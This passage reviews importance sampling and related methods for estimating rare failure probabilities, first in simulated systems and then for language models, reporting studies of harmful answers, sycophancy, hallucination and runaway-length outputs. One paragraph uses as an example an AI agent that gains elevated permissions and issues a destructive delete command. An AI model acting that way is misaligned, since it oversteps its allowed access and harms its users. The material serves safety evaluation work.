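The warning and the reassurance are consistent, and a bound in Bai and colleagues' proof covers both. Split the failure set into a part that the proposal covers and a part that it misses. Let V₁ be the relative variance for the covered part alone, μ₂ the probability of the missed part under p, and r₂ the chance that a run from the proposal lands in the missed part. Then

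δ ≤ √(V₁ / (n(ε − n r₂))) + μ₂/μ,

provided that n r₂ is less than ε. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more runs. The second is the missed share of the failure probability, which does not.

For 10,000 runs drawn from N(4,1) and ε = 5%, the first term is 0.095 for every starting point of the left-hand region in the table above. If the region starts at −5, the second term is 0.009 and the bound is about 10%. If it starts at −3.8, the second term is 0.70 and the bound is 79%. Arief and colleagues' warning applies when μ₂/μ is large, and Bai and colleagues' reassurance applies when it is small.

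A black-box tester does not know μ₂/μ. A search is not guaranteed to find the most likely failure, as the disagreement between Koren's two solvers showed, so the tester cannot safely assume that the search found it and that everything else is negligible.

Even a search that finds the most likely failure can miss most of the failure probability. Suppose there are ten standard Gaussian disturbances and two failure regions on opposite sides of the origin. The first region is everything beyond a flat boundary at distance 4, and its probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The second is everything outside a ball of radius 8 whose nearest edge is 4.5 from the origin. It is further away but more probable, at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, because its boundary curves around the origin. Samples from a Gaussian centred on the most likely failure, with standard deviation 1 in every direction, would almost never land in the second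 region, so the estimate would be about a fifth of the true μ.

The runs also cannot show whether the search missed a region. In the example with one disturbance, 10,000 runs from N(4,1) almost certainly produce the same log whether the left-hand region starts at −3.8, starts at −5 or does not exist. The estimate and its standard error are then the same in all three cases, but if the region starts at −3.8, the true failure probability is more than three times the estimate.

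## Can a missed region be detected or guarded against?

Testers usually judge an importance-sampling estimate by statistics calculated from its own samples. These statistics describe only the failures that the proposal reached, so they can look good even when the proposal has missed most of the failure probability. Guarding against a missed region requires either extra runs or an assumption about the system.

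### The usual warning signs

In the two-region example (failure at 4 or above and at −3.8 or below, with μ = 1.04 × 10⁻⁴), 10,000 runs from N(4,1) reach only the right-hand region and typically give these results:

- The estimate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a calculated relative error of 2.1%.
- The effective sample size of the failing runs, n_F, is about 1,800.
- The largest weight among the failing runs contributes about 0.1% of the estimate.

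All three look reassuring, because they only compare the weights of the observed failures with one another.

A fourth check is whether the weights p/q average about 1 over all runs, including the safe ones, as they should because the probabilities under p sum to 1. In this test they typically average about 0.5, but that is not evidence of a missed region, because the average would be just as low if the left-hand region did not exist. Most of the missing weight belongs to safe, ordinary disturbances around zero and below, which N(4,1) does not have to sample to estimate μ.

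The same check can pass even when a region is missing. If the tester draws 500 runs from p and 500 from N(4,1), and weights them by the pooled density, every weight is below 2 and the average is usually within a few per cent of 1. Yet 96% of such tests contain no failure on the left.

### Why a sample hides its own gaps

The dispersion D of the failing runs' weights is also a chi-square divergence, which measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the mix in use. Its true value would reveal poor coverage, but an estimate from samples may not. In a toy demonstration by Yang and colleagues, the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure set. Most batches of samples miss the other side completely, so the chi-square values calculated from them are far too low. The estimate is least reliable where coverage is worst, because the proposal rarely produces the failures that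 would raise it.

The two-region example shows the same effect if the tester adds a small share of N(−3.8,1) to the proposal:

| Share of runs from N(−3.8,1) | True D | Chance that 1,000 runs include no left-hand failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 127 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 1,300 | 61% |
| 0.01% | about 13,000 | 95% |
| 0 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | almost 100% |

A test without a left-hand failure gives a D of about 1.75 in every row. As the true value rises, the tester becomes more likely to get this reassuring figure.

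Yang and colleagues found that the reverse KL divergence, from q to q*, can be estimated from samples much more reliably. But it is easy to estimate because it gives little weight to failures that q rarely samples. For N(4,1) it is 2.7, and it would be 1.5 if the left-hand region did not exist. A tester who calculated it with the estimated μ would get about 1.5 either way. Yang and colleagues use this divergence to stop a proposal from concentrating too narrowly during training, and warn that it cannot recover failures that the search systematically missed.

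### How many samples would be enough?

The required number of samples is roughly exp(KL) by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, where KL is the KL divergence from q* to q, so each additional unit of divergence multiplies that number by 2.7. Lorek and colleagues give this exponential growth as a reason to make sure a proposal covers the failures before refining it.

If the right-hand region were the only one, exp(KL) would be about 4 for N(4,1), 20 for N(6,1) and 370,000 for N(9,1).

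With both regions included, KL for N(4,1) is 23.3, so the rule gives exp(KL), or about 13 billion runs. That is far too few, since producing one failure on the left takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ runs on average. The rule works well when log(q*/q) is similar for most failures, but here it averages 0.3 on the right and 33.3 on the left. KL averages over both regions, so exp(KL) understates the runs needed for the left one, which is about exp(33.3).

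The divergence can't reveal a missed region either, because it is an average over all failures, weighted by p. A tester who estimated it from the failing runs of N(4,1) would get 1.5 and conclude that a few runs were enough.

### Drawing some samples from p

A defensive mixture protects against missing failures by drawing a fixed share α of the runs from the nominal distribution:

q_def(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)

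Since q_def is at least αp everywhere, no weight exceeds 1/α. The average squared contribution of a run is then at most μ/α, so the variance is at most about 1/α times that of plain Monte Carlo. A mixture with α = 0.1 therefore needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain sampling, however poor q is.

But the cap does not ensure the test finds the second region. With α = 0.1, a run has a probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ of failing on the left, so 10,000 runs produce 0.07 such failures on average. About 93% of tests miss the region and give an estimate near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. In the others, one failure with a weight of 10 adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, which is ten times the true μ.

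| Share α from p | Tests of 10,000 runs that miss the left region | Amount that one left-hand failure adds | Relative variance per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | about 2 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 93% | 0.001 | 67,000 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.0002 | 13,400 |
| 1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 49% | 0.0001 | 9,600 |

In this example, the defensive mixture is less accurate than plain Monte Carlo, though its variance is far lower than that of N(4,1) alone. Its main benefit is that it reveals a missed region once a run lands there. A single failure with a weight of 10 reduces n_F to about 1 and shows the tester where to add a second component before estimating μ again from new runs. With α = 0.1, a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure requires about 415,000 runs.

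The mixture also puts an upper bound on the probability of unseen failures. If no failure appears outside the known region in n runs, the 3/n rule applies to the roughly αn runs drawn from p, so the unseen failures have a total probability of at most 3/(αn) with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.003, about 29 times the true μ.

The defensive component can be a distribution with heavy tails instead of p, as in related work that Lorek and colleagues mention. If the 10% came from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, about 170 of 10,000 runs would fail on the left, and the relative error would be about 13%. This works because the example has only one disturbance. Each additional disturbance irrelevant to the failure multiplies the component's average squared weight by 2.9, so the component is of little use when there are hundreds of such disturbances.

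Lorek and colleagues tested a defensive mixture with α = 0.1 on a problem with two failure regions and μ = 4.79 × 10⁻⁶. With 100,000 samples, its estimates varied by 7.5%, compared with 1.8% for a similar method without the defensive share. Diverting a tenth of the runs to p would alone have raised the error from 1.8% to at most about 1.9%, so most of the difference must come from how the two proposals were fitted.

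### Searching for several regions

Another approach is to make the search itself look for regions that it has not found yet. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, borrow an idea from evolutionary algorithms, where "niching" keeps a population spread over several peaks. Their method searches as follows:

1. Draw a starting point from p and run a short Markov chain from it. Start the next chain from the most dangerous point so far, and accept only points that are at least as dangerous. Continue until the system fails or the search gets stuck.
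2. Record the end point, whether it is a failure or a dead end.
3. Start again, but reject any point that lies on the same "hill" as a recorded one, judged by the halfway test from their branching version of subset simulation.
4. If the method keeps rejecting starting points, add increasing amounts of noise to them. Stop when this no longer helps or when the number of failures found exceeds a set limit, 10 by default.

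In the two-region example, let the danger score be the distance to the nearer failure boundary, made negative while the system is safe. Suppose the first search ends at 4. For a new starting point of 1, the halfway point is 2.5, which is more dangerous than 1, so the method rejects it. For a starting point of −2, the halfway point is 1, which is safer than both ends, so the method accepts it and the second search moves towards −3.8. The method rejects every starting point above −1.2, but about one draw in nine from p lies below that, so the second search can start almost immediately.

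The method then starts a longer Markov chain at each failure it found and keeps the chain inside the failure set. It fits a mixture proposal to the results, starting with one component per chain. The chains rarely cross from one region to another, so the number of points in a region does not measure the region's probability. Likelihood ratios correct each component's share. Finally, the method draws weighted samples in batches of 250 until the calculated relative error is below 10%.

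Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared it with two methods that move towards failure in stages, one using Markov chains and the other a version of the cross-entropy method. The table gives the average of 100 estimates for versions with about 100 disturbances and, in brackets, the standard deviation of those estimates as a percentage of the average.

| Problem | Reference μ | Markov chains in stages | Cross-entropy | Niching |
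|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breitung's two-branch example | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (231%) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (10%) |
| Formula with a safe barrier before the likeliest failure | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ (406%) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (995%) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (11%) |
| Two masses on springs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ (310%) | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ (6%) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (12%) |
| Vehicle suspension | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ (382%) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (10%) |
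| Losses in a loan portfolio | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ (22%) | 1.8 × 10⁻³ (6%) | 1.8 × 10⁻³ (12%) |

As with the pendulum, repeating the whole search is not a safe check. The system of masses on springs has two separate failure regions, one about three times as probable as the other. Its cross-entropy estimates varied by only 6% between repeats, but averaged a third of the reference value.

Niching needed between 9,000 and 19,000 simulator runs per estimate in these tests. The first four problems originally have only two or three inputs, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO split each one into many smaller inputs to raise the number of disturbances. The portfolio problem has about 100 original inputs but only one important failure region. Niching still worked there, but it took 14,300 runs versus 8,200 for the cross-entropy method, because it treated parts of one complicated region as separate regions.

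Its estimates also appear slightly too low. On the two-branch problem, the average of 100 estimates was about 4% below the exact answer, more than chance would explain. The stopping rule is a likely cause, because the method stops as soon as the calculated error is small.

Like splitting, the method depends on a graded danger score that leads the search to each region. The halfway test can also treat two regions as one if the point between them lies in a third. Kinnear and DiazDelaO say the method will almost certainly underestimate μ if the number of important regions exceeds its limit. The method estimates the effective number of regions, and they recommend raising the limit and starting again if this estimate comes close to the limit.

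### Mixtures that cover first and fit later

Lorek and colleagues' constrained Gaussian mixtures, in which every component's covariance stays above half that of p, are also meant to cover several regions. The first stage keeps the most dangerous samples and fits the mixture to them without likelihood ratios. With ratios, a few heavily weighted samples could dominate the fit. In the two-region example, the 100 most dangerous of 1,000 draws from p would include about 40 on the right and 60 on the left, so a mixture could place components on both sides from the first round.

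Lorek and colleagues ran a test close to the two-region example, in which failure means that a standard Gaussian variable is more than 4 from zero in either direction. The true probability is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. A mixture of 20 components with the covariance limit gave the same value after the fitting stage, and estimates from 100,000 samples each varied by 0.5%. They also tried replacing the first stage with repeated uphill searches from different starting points, and found that these could systematically miss regions.

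The limit on the covariance does not by itself ensure coverage of every failure region. N(4,1) satisfies the limit because its variance of 1 is above 0.5. Its estimate therefore has a finite variance, but the relative variance in the two-region example is 4.8 × 10¹⁴ per run. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture may still miss regions. In two of their problems, one of the constrained methods gave positive, finite estimates in all 20 trials, but the estimates varied substantially.

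### A bound that assumes nothing about the failure set

A tester can look for an upper bound on μ that holds even if the search missed a failure region, rather than estimate μ accurately. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives one for a set of starting states from which a controller is supposed to operate safely. Engineers may have calculated this set with a simplified model, so some of the states can lead to failure in a more realistic simulator. The method first roughly locates those states. It then freezes a defensive mixture that samples their area more often, and draws n new starting states from that mixture.

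Let μ̂ be the weighted estimate, V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W = 1/α the largest possible weight, where α is again the share drawn from p. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)).

The second term covers the variation observed in the sample. The third allows for heavily weighted failures the sample may have missed, which is why the method needs a cap on the weights. The bound is valid even if the learned area misses a failure region completely.

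In the two-region example with α = 0.1 and 10,000 runs, the first two terms are typically 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the third is 0.0086 at the 95% level. The bound is correct but about 80 times the true μ. Plain sampling with no failures in 10,000 runs would give a bound of 0.0003.

A better proposal does not help much, because the third term depends only on n, α and β. Even if the proposal covered both regions well, a million runs would give a bound of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while a million plain runs would typically give 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted bound becomes tighter than the plain one only when plain sampling would produce about 2,600 failures with α = 0.1, or about 90 with α = 0.5.

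For more common failures, though, the bound approaches μ faster than with plain sampling if the proposal matches the failures well. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Both rates held approximately in the paper's simulation of a car that has to brake behind another. The candidate set assumed that the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3.

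### A bound that assumes monotone failures

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), gets a tighter bound by assuming that failures are monotone. This means that if a set of disturbances makes the system fail, increasing any of them cannot make it safe again. If a run is safe, all milder combinations of disturbances must therefore be safe too.

Breitung's two-branch example, in which early thresholds misled subset simulation, shows that monotonicity can give a tight bound. The system fails if a reaches 4 or b reaches 5, so a run with a = 3.9 and b = 4.9 is safe. Because the system is monotone, that result implies that every failure must have a above 3.9 or b above 4.9. The probability of that is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, so one run gives an upper bound about 1.5 times the true μ of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

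A single run is less informative when disturbances add up. If the system fails when a + b reaches 6, μ is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Five safe runs at (1, 4.9), (2, 3.9), (3, 2.9), (4, 1.9) and (4.9, 1) give a bound of 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times μ. More runs close to the boundary would tighten the bound, but with many disturbances, tracing the boundary closely takes a very large number of runs.

Deep-PrAE therefore combines the safe runs with a neural network:

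1. Collect safe and failing runs with any search method, such as the cross-entropy method or splitting.
2. Train a network to tell them apart, then lower its threshold until it labels as failing every combination that no safe run has ruled out. If the system is monotone, the network now misses no failures, though it also labels some safe combinations as failing.
3. Find the dominating points of the network's failure set and use them to build a proposal. This is possible because the tester knows the network's equations.
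4. Estimate the probability of the network's failure set by importance sampling. This is an estimate of an upper bound on μ.

Arief and colleagues call the resulting guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate because it only requires that the estimate not fall well below μ, even if it is not close to μ. The bound is tight if the network fits the failure set well, and too high but still valid if the fit is poor. A similar approximation from the inside, containing only combinations known to fail, gives a lower bound.

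If the system is not monotone, the bound can be wrong. In the two-region example, a tester who assumed monotonicity would conclude from a safe run at X = 3.9 that every value below 3.9 is safe, including the failure region on the left. The resulting bound of 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ is less than half the true μ. The tester could fix this by using the size of the disturbance, |X|, instead of X, but only after learning that both directions are dangerous. Risk may also not be monotone in a pedestrian's speed at the crosswalk, since walking a little faster may put the pedestrian in front of the car, while running may get them across before it arrives.

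### What no method can promise

Suppose a tester knows p but assumes nothing about which disturbances cause failure. The possible disturbances can be divided into a million pieces, each with probability 10⁻⁶ under p. A test of 10,000 runs can land in at most 10,000 pieces, so at least one piece has no more than a 1% chance of receiving a run. If the system fails only in that piece, μ is 10⁻⁶ and the test has at least a 99% chance of missing the failure. An adaptive search does no better, because until a run lands in the failing piece, every result is the same as for a system that never fails.

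The same argument limits every upper bound. After n runs without a failure, no method can guarantee at the 95% level that μ is below 0.95/n, whatever proposal it uses. Plain sampling gives a bound of about 3/n, so even a perfect method could tighten this by a factor of only about three. To guarantee that μ is below 10⁻⁶, any method needs at least 950,000 runs.

A method can beat this limit only by using information about the system, such as a danger score known to rise before every failure, the system's equations, or the knowledge that its failures are monotone. In the two-branch example, one safe run gave a bound of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ because the system was monotone. Without that assumption, any method would need at least 19,500 runs for a 95% guarantee at the same level.

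## How are rare-failure probabilities estimated for language models?

Unlike simulated traffic, a language model provides an exact nominal distribution for part of the randomness. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate p for any answer to a given prompt. There is no such formula for the prompts users send. Some methods therefore deal with random answers to a fixed prompt, and others with random prompts.

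### Random answers and random prompts

Let g(x) be the probability that the model fails when it answers prompt x. If users send prompt x with probability p(x), the failure probability for one use is

μ = Σ p(x) g(x),

summed over all prompts. A method that fixes the prompt estimates a single g(x), and the only disturbances are the sampled tokens. A method that varies the prompt often removes the token randomness through greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. Every g(x) is then 0 or 1, and μ is the probability of drawing a prompt that leads to failure.

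An estimate of μ depends on both which prompts are drawn and which answers are sampled, and precision about one cannot make up for a gap in the other. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to failure 10% of the time, and every other prompt leads to failure once in a billion answers. Then μ is about 10⁻⁵. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts and measures g(x) perfectly for each has a 90% chance of drawing none of the dangerous ones, and would put μ at 10⁻⁹. If every prompt instead had the same g(x) of 10⁻⁵, a single prompt would be enough, but the tester would need ten million answers to it to estimate μ within a 10% error by counting failures.

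### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated g(x) for 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT. None of the requests used a jailbreak, wording designed to get round a model's safety training. They first drew 10,000 answers to each request from each of five openly available models at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A separate judge model classified each answer as harmful or not.

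| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each request gets one greedy answer, but not when it gets 10,000 sampled ones.

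The last column depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of the requests. This judge appears to do better than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because Olmo's figure is only 17.9%. But estimating a harm probability near 10⁻⁴ requires a judge with a false-positive rate well below 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes.

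To estimate g(x) from fewer samples, they used an altered version of each model as the proposal. The alteration shifts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), which makes harmful answers more common. Likelihood ratios then convert the results back to the original model's probabilities. Three settings control how far the proposal departs from the original:

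- the strength of the alteration
- the share α of the original model's token probabilities mixed in at every step
- the point in the answer after which the original model takes over, so that all later factors of the likelihood ratio equal 1

Mixing at each token caps that token's ratio at 1/α, but it hardly limits the weight of a whole answer, which is the product of these ratios. With α = 0.1 and 20 altered tokens, the cap on that weight is 10²⁰. A defensive mixture caps the whole weight at 1/α because it draws a fraction α of entire runs from p.

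Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the requests to choose the settings for one proposal per model, then used that proposal for all 313 requests. Most estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and report that 500 weighted samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 95% of tests with 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer.

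However, the plain estimates are unreliable at that level, because ten thousand samples contain only one harmful answer on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose plain estimate was zero. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ is therefore included only if it happens to produce a harmful answer, and its plain estimate is then at least ten times too high. The comparison is convincing for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above but much less so near 10⁻⁴.

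They also applied the method to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (stating invented facts), two faults that can occur without a harmful request. They tested two models on 20 leading questions for each fault. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer fault.

### Training a proposal without example failures

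Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of harmful answers to build the proposal and some harmful samples to choose its settings. For a failure with probability 10⁻⁸, the tester may have neither. Yang and colleagues therefore train the proposal with a signal that is informative even when no sample fails.

Their proposal is the original model with small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine all its token probabilities. Training takes 300 rounds. In each one, the algorithm samples 128 answers from the current proposal and adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

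S − λR.

S is the search signal, which rises as the failure becomes more likely. R is a penalty that sums, over tokens, the reverse KL divergence from the proposal's next-token distribution to the original model's. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and goes up when the effective sample size is below a target and down when the sample size is above it. After training, the tester freezes the proposal and estimates μ from new samples with the usual weights.

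The search signal must cover every way the failure can happen, but it can also reward some behaviour that is not a failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards any delete command would also favour attempts without the permissions. Those attempts waste samples, but they count as zero in the estimate and do not bias it. A signal that is too narrow is worse. If the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, training on delete commands alone could miss that failure region.

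To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed events with known probabilities, so they mostly used harmless ones. The main event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a short text. The tester can easily calculate its probability without ever seeing the token. As the model generates a text in the ordinary way, the tester adds up the probabilities it gives to the token at each step, stopping if the token appears. If that probability is 10⁻⁹ at each of ten steps, the text contributes 10⁻⁸. About a million texts gave reference values with errors of around 1%, even for probabilities near 10⁻⁹. The estimators under test did not use this shortcut, because such shortcuts are rarely available for real failures.

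The study covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. The table gives examples from GPT-2 Small, with the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needs about 3/μ samples for this, enough that at least one failure will probably appear. The last column also accounts for training.

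| Event | μ | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token within 30 tokens (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 77 million | 255 | 1,660 times |
| A rare token within 50 tokens (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three given words in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
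| Three common words in a set order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

On the graphics processor that Yang and colleagues used, the first row corresponds to about 12 days of plain sampling or 11 minutes of training and weighted sampling. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving was more than 800-fold at all three text lengths and every accuracy level they plotted, though even the strictest level allows an error of a factor of three. For common events, training takes far more computation than it saves. In the three-word tests, the two methods needed equal computation at a probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵.

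Three words in any order are harder than three in a set order because the proposal has to cover all six orders. A realistic failure, such as a harmful answer that a model could phrase in thousands of ways, is probably harder still. The tests were also favourable because the search signal for a single token was that token's own average log probability, which matches the event closely. In a small additional test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce one word and then used it for broader and narrower events, and the error grew in both cases.

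The gains were smaller on Gemma-2, which needed about 1,445 weighted samples, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small. Both models are much smaller than those in commercial use. Yang and colleagues explain that they were limited to small models because they had to repeat each estimate enough times to measure its reliability.

### Rewriting answers with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid training a proposal. They sample answers in proportion to

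p(answer) × exp(c × score),

where the score measures the property of interest and c sets how strongly to favour high scores. A Markov chain produces the samples:

1. Cut the current answer at a random point.
2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new answer if its score is high enough according to the acceptance rule. Otherwise, keep the old one.

Because the original model writes the new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The tester does not need to see them, but the interface must allow the model to continue a half-written answer. The tester runs the chain at several values of c, then combines the results with ordinary samples. As in bridge sampling, this final calculation also estimates the unknown normalising constants.

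Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes stories for young children. In one test, they estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chain could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, which exposed an unexpected fault in the model. It gave these texts a high probability although they looked nothing like its training stories.

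The estimated probabilities are rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by almost their full size. They had no independent reference to check these estimates against, and say only that they are probably the right order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that varies smoothly. If a property is zero in almost every answer, the tester would have to find a related measure that rises gradually.

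Yang and colleagues ran the chain on five of their single-token events, using the search signal as the score. For tokens with probabilities of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, its estimates were 3% and 35% too low. For three rarer tokens, with probabilities between 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, it never produced the token, so it estimated zero. They conclude that small edits struggle to find isolated ways for a rare event to happen. But they used one untuned set of values for c, which made the two more common tokens only about two and six times as frequent. With so little skew, 128,000 answers would probably miss the rarer tokens anyway, so the test doesn't show how the chain would perform with a stronger skew.

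### How much the prompt matters

All these estimates hold for one exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, much as different users might, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 with the worst rewording.

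Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates do produce harmful answers readily. The lowest estimates are less trustworthy. One, 5 × 10⁻¹², came from about a thousand weighted samples and is too small to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling. If the proposal missed the most common way of producing a harmful answer to that request, the estimate could be far too low. The true difference between wordings may therefore be smaller than estimated, but the probability for one wording is clearly a poor predictor of the probability for another.

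### Four estimators for random prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt to estimate failure probabilities over random prompts. They used greedy decoding, so only the prompt was random. Each prompt was a sequence of tokens drawn independently from a known distribution, such as that of tokens in English text or Python code. They defined failure as the model producing a particular rare token next.

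Two of their four estimators use importance sampling. Both rely on the target token's logit, which is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities:

- **Independent token gradients.** This method calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, on average, and makes helpful tokens more likely. It still draws every position separately, so it cannot represent combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match.
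- **Metropolis–Hastings.** This method samples whole prompts in proportion to their nominal probability times an exponential function of the target's logit. A Markov chain changes one token at a time, so the method can find combinations.

The other two estimators do not need to find a single failing prompt. They extrapolate from what happens inside the model on ordinary ones:

- **Quadratic logit decomposition.** This method splits the model's last internal activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt.
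- **Gaussian logit difference.** This method records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one, fits a bell-shaped curve to those gaps, and reads off the chance that the gap closes.

The decomposition can estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in the sample, provided the two parts are independent. Suppose the target token appears only if both parts are unusually high, and each is that high in one prompt out of 1,000. A sample of 65,536 prompts contains about 66 where the first part is high and about 66 where the second is, but probably none where both are. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, of which about one in a million would produce the target. If the two parts tend to be high together, however, the estimate is too low.

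Wu and Hilton tested the estimators on models with one, two and four layers. Each estimator could run the model 65,536 times per target token, and reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The two importance-sampling methods did best on average. The token-gradient method did better on the smaller models, and Metropolis–Hastings did better on the larger ones. The decomposition came third. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

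These scores somewhat overstate how well all four methods would work in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. This could correct estimates that were consistently too low, but a tester estimating the probability of a real failure would have no known probabilities to fit the curve to.

Despite the results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for failures. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding a prompt that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling would fail on this model because it has to find failures before it can weight them. A failure that depends on a secret password in the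 prompt would pose a similar problem.

Later work has mostly built on importance sampling. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Amanda Cao and three co-authors made estimation in Wu and Hilton's setting more efficient. Using templates of maths questions, Kim and colleagues moved from meaningless strings of tokens to readable prompts, and from single tokens to complete answers.

### Subset simulation over prompts

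RARETRAP, a method by Eshra and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It applies subset simulation to prompts. This requires a way of changing a prompt slightly, so the method represents each prompt by 200 standard Gaussian numbers. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a small second language model, where every token has a position. The method then picks the token nearest to each point. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. The procedure does not ensure that the tokens form a sensible sentence.

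The tested model then answers the prompt, and the answer receives a danger score. Eshra and colleagues used two scores, answer length and a measure of repetition. In their main tests, failure meant an answer of at least 20,000 tokens or one made up almost entirely of repeated phrases. Such answers waste computing time rather than cause direct harm, but both kinds of failure can be scored by degree, which subset simulation requires.

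Each test began with 200 plain runs and stopped there if at least 20 failed. Otherwise, the method used 1,000 prompts per level and kept the most dangerous tenth of them. The table shows the estimated probability that an answer is at least 20,000 tokens long. The second language model, which defines the prompt distribution, was Qwen3-0.6B in the middle column. In the last column, it was the tested model itself or, for Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, another small model.

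| Tested model | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 0.995 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.090 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.0093 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0033 |
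| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 0.0067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.00034 | – |

Changing the prompt distribution raised the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B by a factor of almost 60, so Eshra and colleagues present the figures as controlled comparisons, not as rates to expect in real use.

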